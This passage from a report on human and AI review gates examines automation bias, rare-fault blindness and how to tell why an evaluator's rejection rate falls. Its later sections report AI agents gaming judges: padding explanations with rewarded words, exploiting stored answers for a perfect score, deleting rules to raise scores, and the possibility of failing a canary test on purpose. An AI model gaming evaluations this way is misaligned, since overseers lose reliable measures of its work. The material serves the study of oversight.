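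Approving a plan is a looser arrangement. The author writes down what the change should do, a person approves that, and the evaluator checks the finished work against it. Anthropic gives a hypothetical example of a page where an insurer's customers can track their claims. The plan requires the page to store results for reuse, because the older system behind it allows only 50 requests a second. The evaluator finds that the page requests fresh data every time it is redrawn. A person who looked only at the code would probably have missed the problem.

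With this approach, the human still judges the purpose of the work but no longer sees how the author carried it out. Faults that the evaluator misses take effect, and so do faults in anything the plan left out. If the person who wrote the plan had not known about the limit of 50 requests, the evaluator would have had no limit to check the page against.

#### Moving the work to the author

Developers favour reducing the work that reaches the reviewer. In the survey, the most popular measure apart from AI review tools was expecting authors to check their own changes before submitting them, and 27% of respondents put it among the two most helpful. Only 18% had seen a team block changes above a certain size. A reject-only evaluator can enforce both measures by rejecting changes that are too large or still have open findings. Little protection is lost because a person still accepts every change,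 but that person also still has to do nearly all the reading.

### A named person

The best argument for having a person accept every output, however many faults they catch, is that someone has to be able to explain why a harmful output took effect and answer for it. Konstantin Ryabitsev made this point in the Linux kernel dispute. Newman and colleagues note that the Debian project and OWASP, a software security organisation, both require human review of all changes, partly because they want a person to be responsible.

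Authors increasingly submit code that an AI wrote, so they may not be able to answer questions about it. In the survey, 49% of respondents said they now more often met authors who could not explain or justify a change, and 26% said less often. When the author cannot explain a change, the reviewer may be the only person who understands it.

Many organisations also require separation of duties, meaning nobody may approve their own work. Anthropic warns that a project can lose this safeguard unnoticed, because GitHub can count a bot's approval towards the required number. Anthropic advises projects to give every file a human owner, require that owner's approval, and keep the owners' passwords and keys away from AI agents.

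The opposite view is that people can't keep this up and shouldn't try. StrongDM, a software company, has told its AI agents that humans must not review code. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a less absolute version at OpenAI, where a team built a product in five months without writing any code by hand. AI agents produced about a million lines in roughly 1,500 changes, or 3.5 per engineer per day. People could review a change but didn't have to, because, Lopopolo writes, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive."

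Each engineer averaged 3.5 changes a day of about 670 lines each, so reading them at ten lines a minute would take almost four hours a day. The team still spent every Friday cleaning up poor AI-written code, until it automated most of that too. Lopopolo cautions that others should not expect the same result without similar investment. The product was an internal test version with some outside testers, so wrongly accepting a change did much less harm than it would at a bank.

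If reviewers must sign off on outputs without enough time to check them, the review is poor and they are still held responsible for it. If only ten reviewers are available for the 922 outputs, each has 92 to read in eight hours, or about five minutes per output. Every output will have a name against it, but the reviewer will often be unable to explain the decision and will take the blame for a fault they had no real chance of finding.

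Meta's arrangement suggests a way to keep a person responsible without having someone review every change. People review a script before its edits can skip review, and authors can use the automatic route only if their team is on call to deal with problems. Someone is therefore responsible for letting each class of changes through, and makes few enough of these decisions to have time for each. When a faulty change gets through, that person can say only that the class had a good record. That is a fair answer about a misspelt label, but a customer whose records are lost will want to know who checked the change.

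## Whether the human approver still checks

The running example assumes that the human catches six of the ten faults the evaluator misses. But an approver with enough time may still accept an output after a glance. In a study Anthropic published in August 2026, people caught only about one in 20 of the dangerous commands that an automated check missed.

### A dangerous command in every session

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. In auto mode, an automated AI check approves or rejects these actions instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares this check with human approvers.

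A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the evaluation was about. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. No dangerous command ran. The automated check judged the same commands.

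| | Human blocked | Human approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the AI check blocked 89.0%. The formula for two checks in series uses the testers' catch rate on the commands the AI check missed. They caught six of those 116 commands, or 5%. Together, the testers and the check would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, barely more than the check alone. If the testers had caught the check's misses at the same rate as the other commands, they would have caught about 17. With only six catches, their true catch rate on the misses could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%.

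At 5%, the approver in the running example would spend 231 hours reading 922 outputs and stop half a faulty one.

The testers also blocked fewer of the dangerous commands later in a session, falling from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check blocked the same share throughout.

The testers may have been less careful than they would be at work, because the code was not their own. But people who know they are being evaluated usually take more care. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user had not asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But an AI model graded the harm, and people who choose manual approval may be doing different work from those who choose auto mode.

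Approving a command is also different from accepting finished work, because a permission prompt interrupts someone who is busy with something else. A careful reviewer who sits down to check finished work probably catches more than 5%.

The parallel set-up, by contrast, may have overstated how well humans check. The testers and the check each judged every command, and no tester had reason to think that an AI had already passed it. In a reject-only design, the approver knows that the evaluator has examined everything in the queue, and may check less carefully as a result.

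Finally, Anthropic was testing its own product. In a blog post about the announcement, Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, agreed that constant confirmation doesn't keep people safe, but noted that the check would still have let through 11% of the commands. In an earlier test on 52 dangerous actions from real sessions at the company, the check missed 17%, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. An attentive user could catch these cases, because users know what they agreed to. Anthropic therefore calls the check "arguably a regression" for anyone who reviews every action carefully, and still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

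People who check work after an evaluator could therefore add a good deal, although most of these testers did not. At least four things can stop an approver from checking, and they call for different remedies.

### Trust in the machine's verdict

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) separates errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem the automated system did not flag. When the evaluator can only reject work, the approver mostly risks errors of omission, because the faults that reach them are the ones the evaluator missed.

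The best evidence comes from radiologists. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a review from November 2026, describes 11 radiologists who read 18,680 chest X-rays over four months. AI shortened their reading by only 1.5 seconds per image, and only when it found nothing. *Automation bias in action* (2026), a conference abstract on mammograms, links false negatives from an AI to worse performance by the readers. Diagnostic Imaging (2026), reporting on mammography research by Taib and colleagues, warns that radiologists may be most likely to miss a cancer when the AI finds nothing, because that result can make them search less themselves. The radiologists in that research handled false warnings well.

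In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists checked mammograms after a first reader, either a colleague or an AI. The first reader had missed a cancer in 52 readings, and the second reader found it in 20 of them (38%). That is far better than 5%, but the radiologists were looking for one kind of fault, which they had trained for years to find, and 85 of the 220 women had cancer.

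These radiologists were about twice as likely to overturn a wrong opinion from the AI as one from a colleague, mostly by dismissing its false warnings. When they knew that the first reader was an AI, the share of cases in which they corrected it rose from 13.6% to 19.1%. They also dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked. Distrust of an AI's warnings does not help an approver who sees only the outputs it did not flag.

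An older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, shows how quickly trust can form. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. An approver working behind a decent evaluator would see a much lower error rate than 12 in 40, because the evaluator would rarely fail to reject bad work, and trust would have far longer to grow.

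When an evaluator fails to flag a problem, people can do worse than they would with no evaluator. Patterson and Kunar cite experiments in which readers missed more cancers when a computer aid failed to mark them than when they had no aid. The earlier claim that an evaluator with only a veto can't do worse than no evaluator holds only if the human reads as carefully as before, and these experiments suggest they may not.

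### Habit

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, but that alone doesn't show carelessness, because most commands are safe. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect approver would approve 99.9%. Testers caught 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and 5% later, which is better evidence of habit, although each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people.

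Many users stop answering prompts altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about AI agents and users' files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, often because the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a prompt to run setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a wish to keep moving rather than growing trust.

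*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. Rather than simply becoming careless, these users seem to have switched from checking each step to monitoring the agent's work as a whole.

### Rare faults

People miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Jeremy Wolfe, a psychologist who studies visual search, and his colleagues demonstrated this *low-prevalence effect*. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people in the group's experiments missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when 1% did. *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, which Wolfe co-wrote, extended the finding to breast screening. Among apparently real patients, 1% of whom had cancer, clinicians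 missed cancers that readers found when half the cases were cancers.

Signal detection theory explains how this can happen without any loss of skill. Suppose each output arouses some suspicion, and the approver rejects it if the suspicion exceeds a threshold. Faulty outputs arouse more suspicion on average than sound ones, by d standard deviations. If d is 2.5, a threshold that misses 7% of faults also rejects about 15% of sound outputs. A higher threshold that misses 30% of faults rejects only 2.4% of sound outputs. An approver can move from the lower threshold to the higher one just by becoming more reluctant to object.

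*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people raised their threshold for reporting one by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, while their ability to tell targets from distractors did not reliably change. Professionals raised their threshold about as much as novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the average is probably somewhat too high.

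Raising the threshold is partly reasonable, just as Sah and Stiglitz's screens should be more lenient when another screen checks the same project. If the odds against a fault become k times as long and the costs of the two errors stay the same, the best threshold rises by

ln(k) / d

In the running example, the evaluator raises the odds that work is sound from 19 to 1 to about 91 to 1, so k is 4.8 and the approver's threshold should rise by 0.63. An approver who makes this change will catch about 35% of the remaining faults instead of 60%, even if those faults are no harder to spot. A better evaluator would make faults rarer still, so a sensible approver would catch an even smaller share of them.

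Mind wandering may matter as much as an approver's threshold for rejecting work. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people to search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of images, and concluded that people miss rare targets mainly because their minds wander. If they are right, giving approvers shorter sessions will help more than telling them to be stricter.

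### Someone else's responsibility

An approver may also check less because someone else has already checked and will share the blame, though the evidence for this is thinner. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation from October 2026, radiology residents read breast images alongside AI risk estimates, some of them wrong. When residents categorized a case correctly despite a wrong estimate, they still changed the patient's treatment plan to follow the estimate 19.4% of the time. They chose the wrong category but the right plan in only 4.3% of evaluations. The researchers describe the changed plans as delegating responsibility, but the residents may have trusted the AI more about what to do than about what an image contained.

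The radiologists in Sossavi's study deferred more to a colleague than to an AI. This may be partly because a colleague, unlike an AI, can answer for a mistake, although the AI's many false warnings had also given them reason to doubt it. If accountability did play a part, adding a second human approver could make the first one less careful.

### Judging before seeing the verdict

If people trust the AI's verdict too much, an organisation can make them commit to their own judgement before they see it. Psychologists call such measures cognitive forcing. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that they reduce automation bias in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations do. It also reports that three of these measures failed in a study of 373 people who judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. The measures that work best also tend to annoy people most, according to *An Experimental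 Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026).

An AI's verdict can also influence approvers who judge the work first. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents rated mammograms and then saw the AI's output. When they changed their confidence but not their rating, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement.

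This remedy is awkward in a reject-only design, because the approver knows that the evaluator passed every output in the queue. To hide the verdicts, the organisation would have to send the approver all 1,000 outputs and apply the evaluator's blocks afterwards. That adds 78 readings, but it also raises the fault rate in the queue from 1.1% to 5%, which should weaken the low-prevalence effect. The extra work is small, since the evaluator saved only about 2% of the readings once authors resubmitted their work.

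However, Anthropic's testers had no verdict to rely on and still caught only six of the 116 cases the check missed. Hiding the verdict removes one cause of rubber-stamping, but people can still approve out of habit.

### Planting faults

Real threats are rare in passengers' bags, so airports test screeners with planted ones. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes software that adds stored images of guns, knives and bombs to the X-ray images of bags. When a screener spots one, the system reveals that it was a test. Many countries require this, and airports also use it to identify screeners who miss too many planted images. These images sometimes look unrealistic, which could teach screeners to spot them instead of real threats.

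Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested the principle on students who searched for a letter T or O among similar shapes. They added 50 images with known targets to a block of 150 or 250 ordinary ones and told the students afterwards where each planted target was. In one of the four experiments, which also tested leaving out that feedback, the students found 74.4% of the ordinary targets with planted images and 68.7% when no images were planted. False alarms did not increase.

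Students mainly got better at finding targets that resembled the planted ones. When every planted target was one of the two letters, they got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking showed that they looked first at shapes similar to the letter they had seen most often, which may explain the result. Planted faults therefore have to resemble the faults that the evaluator misses. If an organisation plants wrong calculations but the evaluator mostly overlooks missing sections, the approvers will mainly get better at finding wrong calculations.

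Planting faults to keep approvers attentive takes a lot of their time. Adding one planted fault for every five outputs would give the approver in the running example 184 more outputs to read, which takes 46 hours. A gain of 5.7 percentage points on ten faults is about half a fault, so each extra fault caught would take roughly 80 hours, compared with about 39 for the reading itself. The gain might be larger for an approver who starts at a 5% catch rate, but we can't tell that from students who already found two targets in three. Planting is easier to justify if the organisation also uses the results to measure catch rates. In either case, the organisation needs a dependable way to withdraw any planted fault that the approver accepts.

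Giving the approver feedback on every output could backfire. Caruso and colleagues found that people raised their threshold more when they learned after each image whether they had been right, probably because most of the feedback confirmed that nothing was there. An approver should therefore hear about planted faults, especially missed ones, but not about every correct approval.

Becker and colleagues also report that, in the laboratory, neither making people wait before answering nor showing them which parts of an image they had not looked at removed the effect. Results for adding a second human reader are mixed. Requiring approvers to keep a change open for five minutes probably won't make them check it more carefully.

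### Fewer and larger decisions

Claude Code's users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of Claude's plans. People evidently engage more with a plan than with one more command after dozens of others. But the 39% doesn't measure how often users catch bad plans, since they may reject a sound plan simply because they want something else.

An organisation can ask for approval less often by letting the agent act freely in a *sandbox*, a closed environment where its actions can do little damage. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that this cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%. A session with 100 prompts would then have 16, all within the range where the testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands instead of 5%. But 17% is still poor, so the remaining decisions also have to be easier to get right.

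Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested what information the human approver should see. Eighty volunteers each decided on 12 requests from an AI agent, half of them unsafe. Often the agent's earlier steps made a request unsafe. In one scenario, the user had allowed the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent asked to send a file it had built from the raw invoices.

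With an ordinary short prompt, volunteers approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. They approved 32.5% when they could also see the user's original instruction and a full log of the agent's steps, and 24.2% when the prompt also stated what the action would result in. The last improvement could be chance, but the overall fall is large. The short prompt did not give volunteers enough information. Neither the rarity of unsafe requests nor long habit explains the 55%, since half of the requests were unsafe and each volunteer made only 12 decisions.

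Better information also made the volunteers slower and stricter. Their median decision took 33 seconds instead of 16, and they wrongly refused 14.2% of safe requests instead of 8.3%. At those rates, the approver in the running example would catch about three more faults among the 922 outputs and wrongly reject about 53 more sound ones. That is worthwhile if accepting a faulty output is more than about 17 times as bad as rejecting a sound one. A real approver would probably be less strict, though, because faults would be far rarer than in the experiment.

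Larger decisions suit work that the approver can undo. For an irreversible deletion, a separate prompt that states what will be deleted is still better, as long as the approver rarely sees such prompts.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Software that screens job applicants or scores people's credit generally counts as high-risk, but a tool that reviews ordinary code usually does not. The people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias.

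Article 14 goes further for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law allows exceptions for policing and border control. Separate confirmation matters because two people working together may each leave the checking to the other.

The rules for high-risk systems were due to start applying in August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. That regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. According to the law firm VdA, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products or used as a safety component in them.

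Awareness of automation bias is a modest safeguard. Sossavi's radiologists corrected more mistakes when they knew that an AI had made the first reading, but awareness doesn't address rarity or habit. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that nobody can approve every action of an agent that plans and acts over a long task. Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate for the person in charge. Unless regulators read "effectively" as requiring evidence, a company could comply by giving its approvers training, a stop button and the authority to refuse, even if they catch one in 20 of the faults that the AI missed.

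## What a falling rejection rate means

The fifth premise of the case for a reject-only design is that an organisation can tell over time whether the gate still works. The rejection rate is the easiest number to watch because the system already records it. If it falls from 7.8% to 4.8% over a few months, the work may have improved, or the evaluator may be missing more faults.

### One rate and three unknowns

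The rejection rate depends on three other rates:

rejection rate = fault rate × catch rate + (1 − fault rate) × wrongful rejection rate

The last of these is the share of sound outputs that the evaluator rejects. One equation can't determine three unknowns, so very different situations can produce the same 4.8%.

| What changed | Faulty outputs per 1,000 | Faulty rejected | Sound rejected | Rejection rate | Faulty outputs that reach the human |
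|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50 | 40 | 38 | 7.8% | 10 |
| Authors make fewer faults | 10 | 8 | 40 | 4.8% | 2 |
| The catch rate drops from 80% to 20% | 50 | 10 | 38 | 4.8% | 40 |
| The evaluator makes fewer wrongful rejections | 50 | 40 | 8 | 4.8% | 10 |

The obvious next step is to check the rejections, since each should name a fault. At the start, 51% of them are right. That share rises to 83% if the evaluator has become better at sparing sound work, but falls to 17% if the authors have improved and to 21% if the evaluator has stopped noticing faults. A few dozen rejections aren't enough to tell the last two cases apart reliably. Doing that requires examining the work the evaluator let through or testing it on known faults.

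A steady rejection rate isn't reassuring either. If the number of faulty outputs rose to 200 and the catch rate fell to 23%, the evaluator would reject 46 faulty outputs and 32 sound ones. The rejection rate would still be 7.8%, but 154 faulty outputs would reach the human.

Rejection rates also fluctuate by chance when there are few outputs. With 100 outputs a week and a 7.8% rejection rate, an ordinary week can have anywhere from about 3 to 13 rejections. A fall from 78 rejections to 48 in 1,000 outputs is very unlikely to be chance.

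### Why the rate can fall

**Better work** is the good explanation for a falling rejection rate, but it also makes a larger share of the evaluator's objections wrong. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) tested six AI judges on the work of AI agents that handle patient records. The strongest judge's warnings would be right 63% of the time if 5% of the agents' runs contained a fault, but only 25% of the time if 1% did. Authors whose work has improved will therefore find that most objections are mistaken, and someone may relax an evaluator that works as well as before.

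A falling rejection rate may mean that the evaluator has changed. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared the scores that old and new versions of three open models gave the same research proposals. The new version of Mistral-Small gave 93% of the proposals the same score, but it still wrote comments specific to each one, so someone who read only the comments probably wouldn't have noticed. The new version of Qwen was more lenient than the old one. Both results contradict the common assumption that newer judges are stricter.

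The rejection rate can also fall because the evaluator crashes, even if the evaluator itself hasn't changed. If it crashed on 38% of outputs and the system counted each crash as no objection, the rate would fall from 7.8% to 4.8%. Counting completed reviews separately would reveal the crashes.

The rejection rate can fall because an AI author has learned what the evaluator accepts, even if its work is no better. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a language model answer school maths problems, judge its own answers and train on those verdicts. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, so the rejection rate fell from 28% to 6%, but the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%.

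The model's accuracy stayed low because it had to answer without writing out its reasoning. When it could reason and got most answers right, acceptance exceeded accuracy by only 9 to 13 percentage points. Zhou points out that this gap can never exceed the share of answers that are wrong. In the running example, fully adapted authors could get all 50 faulty outputs past the evaluator, which would then reject 3.8% of outputs, all of them sound. Zhou found the same pattern without training, when the judge simply picked the best of several attempts.

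**The mix of work may have changed.** Suppose the evaluator rejects 2% of documentation changes and 13.6% of code changes. If half of the work is documentation, the overall rate is 7.8%. If documentation grows to 76% of the work, the overall rate falls to 4.8%, even though the rate for each type stays the same. A new mix can also make the evaluator less accurate. *PromptOps* (2026) uses the term "judge drift" for a fixed judge that agrees less with human evaluators because the cases have changed.

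**The rules may have become looser.** Someone may have edited the evaluator's instructions after complaints, or raised how severe a problem must be before the evaluator blocks the work. This is the easiest cause to establish if the organisation keeps a dated record of every change. If the old model is still available, the organisation can also run last month's instructions on this month's outputs and compare the verdicts.

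### Tests that separate the causes

Four tests can help identify why a rejection rate is falling, because each cause produces a different pattern of results. A *frozen reference set* is a fixed collection of outputs that people have already judged.

| Cause | Frozen reference set | Seeded faults | Blind audit of passed outputs | Second evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better work | Same verdicts | Same catch rate | Fewer faults | Also rejects less |
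| Changed evaluator or looser rules | Different verdicts | Usually a lower catch rate | More faults | Rejects as much as before |
| Adapted authors | Same verdicts | Same catch rate, if the faults are of the old kind | More faults | May be fooled too |
| Different mix | Same verdicts | Same within each type of work | Same within each type, unless the new cases are harder | Its overall rate shifts too |

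No single test is enough to show why the rejection rate fell. For example, if authors have adapted to the evaluator, it does as well as ever on the reference set while the audit finds more faults, so both tests are needed to detect the change.

#### A frozen reference set

Better authors can't change the evaluator's verdicts on old outputs, so if those verdicts change, the evaluator has changed. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tested this on two collections of AI-written text with human ratings. The evaluator repeatedly scored a fixed set of 200 items, one for every five new outputs. When Li replaced the evaluator with a different, slightly more lenient model, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on general answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries. Detection on the general answers typically took about 500 outputs. With only 50 fixed items, and one scored for every 20 new outputs, the method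 detected the change in 4 of 60 runs on each collection.

Testing the results repeatedly also raises the chance of a false alarm. A common practice is to run a statistical test after every new observation and raise the alarm whenever the result would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. If nothing has changed, twenty independent tests of this kind have a 64% chance of giving at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95²⁰). In Li's comparison, this practice raised false alarms in 75% of the runs on general answers in which nothing had changed. Li instead keeps a running total, like a gambler's stake, that grows when the judge's scores move away from their old relation to the human ratings. If nothing has changed, the chance that this total ever reaches ten times its starting value is at most one in ten, however often one checks it.

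Zhang and Yang propose a one-off check of about 200 calls before an organisation switches to a new version of its evaluator. If all scores have shifted together, the organisation can recalibrate them. If the order of the items has changed, it has to score the work again. If the scores no longer separate good from bad, it should not use the new version. The reference set for this check has to resemble ordinary work, because one new model looked clearly stricter on the researchers' specially chosen items but much less so on ordinary proposals. Mistral's scores collapsed on proposals but still separated good from bad in code review.

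#### Seeded faults

Planting known errors measures an evaluator's catch rate directly, but only if the evaluator also sees a sound version of the same output, because an evaluator that objects to everything catches every planted error. Ghafouri therefore made 416 faulty copies of 193 correct runs, each with one known error, and had the judges assess both the originals and the copies. When the judges saw only the final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct runs and could not tell them from the faulty copies.

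With the full record, the judges caught 84% of the faults on average, but they caught 99% of swapped units and only 49% of cases in which the agent had misreported a value from the record. Some judges noticed the wrong value and still called the run safe. *EngTrace* (2025) planted 60 misstated rules or formulas in engineering solutions, and four AI judges recognised at most about a third of them as errors. Organisations have to report the catch rate by type of fault, because one that plants only swapped units would greatly overestimate its evaluator.

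Twenty planted faults are enough to detect a collapse in the evaluator's catch rate, but not a gradual decline. An evaluator that catches 80% of faults would find about 16 of the 20, and one that catches 20% would find about four. But finding 16 is consistent with a true catch rate anywhere from about 58% to 92%.

#### A blind audit

Someone can carefully re-examine a random sample of the outputs the evaluator passed. If a perfect auditor finds no faults in 300 of them, the fault rate among passed outputs is probably below 1%. This follows from the 3/n bound that Tan describes, often called the *rule of three*.

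Much smaller samples can show why the rejection rate fell. If the catch rate has dropped to 20%, 4.2% of the passed outputs are faulty. Auditing 70 of them and finding no faults would rule that out with 95% confidence, and would take about 18 hours at 15 minutes each. If the authors' work had improved instead, the fault rate among passed outputs would be 0.2%, and showing that would take about 1,500 audited outputs without a fault.

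The auditor's catch rate matters just as much. In 300 passed outputs, a perfect auditor would find 0.6 faults on average if the authors had improved and 12.6 if the evaluator had failed. An auditor who caught only 5% of faults, like the testers who approved dangerous commands, would find 0.6 on average even if the evaluator had failed. The organisation should therefore hide some known faults in the audit sample and mix in outputs the evaluator rejected, so that the auditor can't assume everything has passed.

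*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a system that does much of this. Each week, people assess about 300 short texts that explain product recommendations, including some the AI judge accepted, some it sent for revision and some it dropped. The sample favours newer products, where drift is most likely. If the judge agrees with the majority of the human raters much less often than a typical rater does, the team revises the judge's instructions, and a person reviews the new version before it goes live. The weekly assessments also found kinds of fault that the instructions didn't mention and that an agreement score would have missed.

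In a reject-only design, the approver's refusal rate is another signal, and it takes less work to collect because a person already reads every output that passes. If the approver catches 60% of the faults that reach them, they normally refuse six outputs per 1,000. That number would fall to about one if the authors had improved and rise to 24 if the evaluator had failed. The rate is worth recording, but an approver who has stopped paying attention, as people tend to when faults are rare, would refuse almost nothing in either case.

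#### A second evaluator

A second evaluator that reads the same outputs can show whether the first has changed, but it is much less useful when the models producing the work have adapted. Zhou had models from three developers judge the wrong answers from the self-trained model. A panel that accepted an answer only if all three agreed let through 55% of the wrong answers, up from 44% before the training.

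Making the judge write down its own answer before assessing the one it was given helped far more, cutting the share of wrong answers it accepted from 71.9% to 1.2%. Maths problems have a single right answer, though, so this method would be harder to apply to a design or a report. A reviewer of a code change could at least list what the change ought to do before reading it.

Where a rule can express the fault, the most dependable second evaluator is an ordinary program. In *From Prose to Properties* (2026), such a checker found all 553 planted faults in recorded research results, while two AI judges with the same evidence found 61.8% and 57.7%. In Ghafouri's test, a rule-based checker alone found 71% of the faults, a majority of the AI judges found 87%, and together they found 97%. A program also gives the same verdict on the same output every time, so if its rejections fall along with the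 AI evaluator's, the work has changed.

### Planted cases that nobody should pass

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes what happened to these measurements in self-improving systems. One AI repeatedly rewrote a second AI's instructions to raise the second AI's score, which often came from an AI judge. Most of the work was reviewing contracts.

In one case, the new instructions made the agent fill its explanations with words the judge rewarded. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at finding defects. In another, an agent scored 100% (47 out of 47) after finding stored answers in its workspace, but 68.1% without access to them.

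The team discovered the stored answers because one of the 47 test cases contained a mistake. It required the agent to report a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation. No honest reading of the contract would support that, so a perfect score showed that something was wrong. Wahi now recommends deliberately including such a case, which he calls a canary, in every set of tests. A canary can reveal cheating even if nobody knows how the agent cheated, but an agent could avoid detection by failing it on purpose.

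An organisation can apply the same idea in reverse to a reject-only gate by planting 20 blatant faults in every 1,000 outputs. A working evaluator must then reject at least about 20 of those outputs. If it rejects fewer, something is broken.

A reference set can also be wrong. A program that loaded human decisions into one of Wahi's tests had reversed some of them, so the agent lost points for correctly reporting missing tax clauses. The AI that rewrote the agent's instructions then deleted the tax rules, and the score improved. People therefore need to check the cases where a good evaluator disagrees with the reference set before they correct the evaluator. Tuning against a small set is also misleading. One judge agreed exactly with the reference scores on 80% of the 15 code directories used to tune it, but on only 51.9% of all 54. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026)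 argues more generally that choosing whatever scores best exaggerates the gain, and that only tests kept out of the loop show how much the exaggeration has grown. Part of a reference set should be hidden from whoever adjusts the evaluator.

Wahi's remedy is close to a reject-only design for AI judgement. Fixed programs check every proposed change first, and an AI reviewer can't overrule a rejection. If the reviewer also accepts the change, the system measures its effect and undoes it if the results get worse. In about 50 rounds, the system blocked or undid 13 changes. The AI reviewer had approved six of those, which then made the results worse, in one case cutting a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. These are small numbers from one family of models, and most of the tests had fewer than 20 cases. But they illustrate why the AI's approval shouldn't be final, since a reviewer that only reads a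 change can't see what it will do.

### A mammography system that needed resetting

A rejection rate can also jump. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes running Google's mammography AI at 12 British screening sites from late 2023, without letting it influence anyone's care. The AI gives each set of images a score, and a threshold determines which women it would call back for further tests. The researchers had set the threshold using images from around 2016.

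After about two weeks, the AI would have called back 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human reader called back 3.8% and 5.3%. After the researchers reset the threshold, the AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%, against 4.7% for the human readers at both services. The researchers had aimed to keep the AI within two percentage points of the first reader, so it still missed the target at the second service.

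Here the researchers could tell whether the evaluator or the work had changed. The AI was the same, and it still ranked images with cancer above normal ones about as well as before. The images had changed, partly because of newer machines. In the earlier data, the AI called back 10.9% of women scanned on a newer machine and 6.3% of those scanned on an older one from the same manufacturer. The human readers had also become more reluctant to call women back, especially at the second service.

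The call-back rate was the only measure available so soon, because nobody yet knew which of the women would turn out to have cancer. Comparing it with a human reader's rate on the same images made it far more informative. But matching the human rate is a sensible target only if that rate is about right, and the same AI would have looked better if the reader had called women back more readily. Rates also varied a great deal from week to week. Only 73 cancers were detected in 9,266 cases over the whole study, so a fall in the share of cancers the AI caught would have taken much longer to notice than the excess call-backs.

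### Correcting the rate for the evaluator's errors

If an organisation has measured the catch rate c and the wrongful rejection rate w, it can work back from the rejection rate r to the fault rate:

fault rate = (r − w) / (c − w)

In the running example, this correction gives (0.078 − 0.04) / (0.80 − 0.04), or 5%. It builds on a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025; presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026) applies the correction to AI judges, in an equivalent form that gives the share of correct answers.

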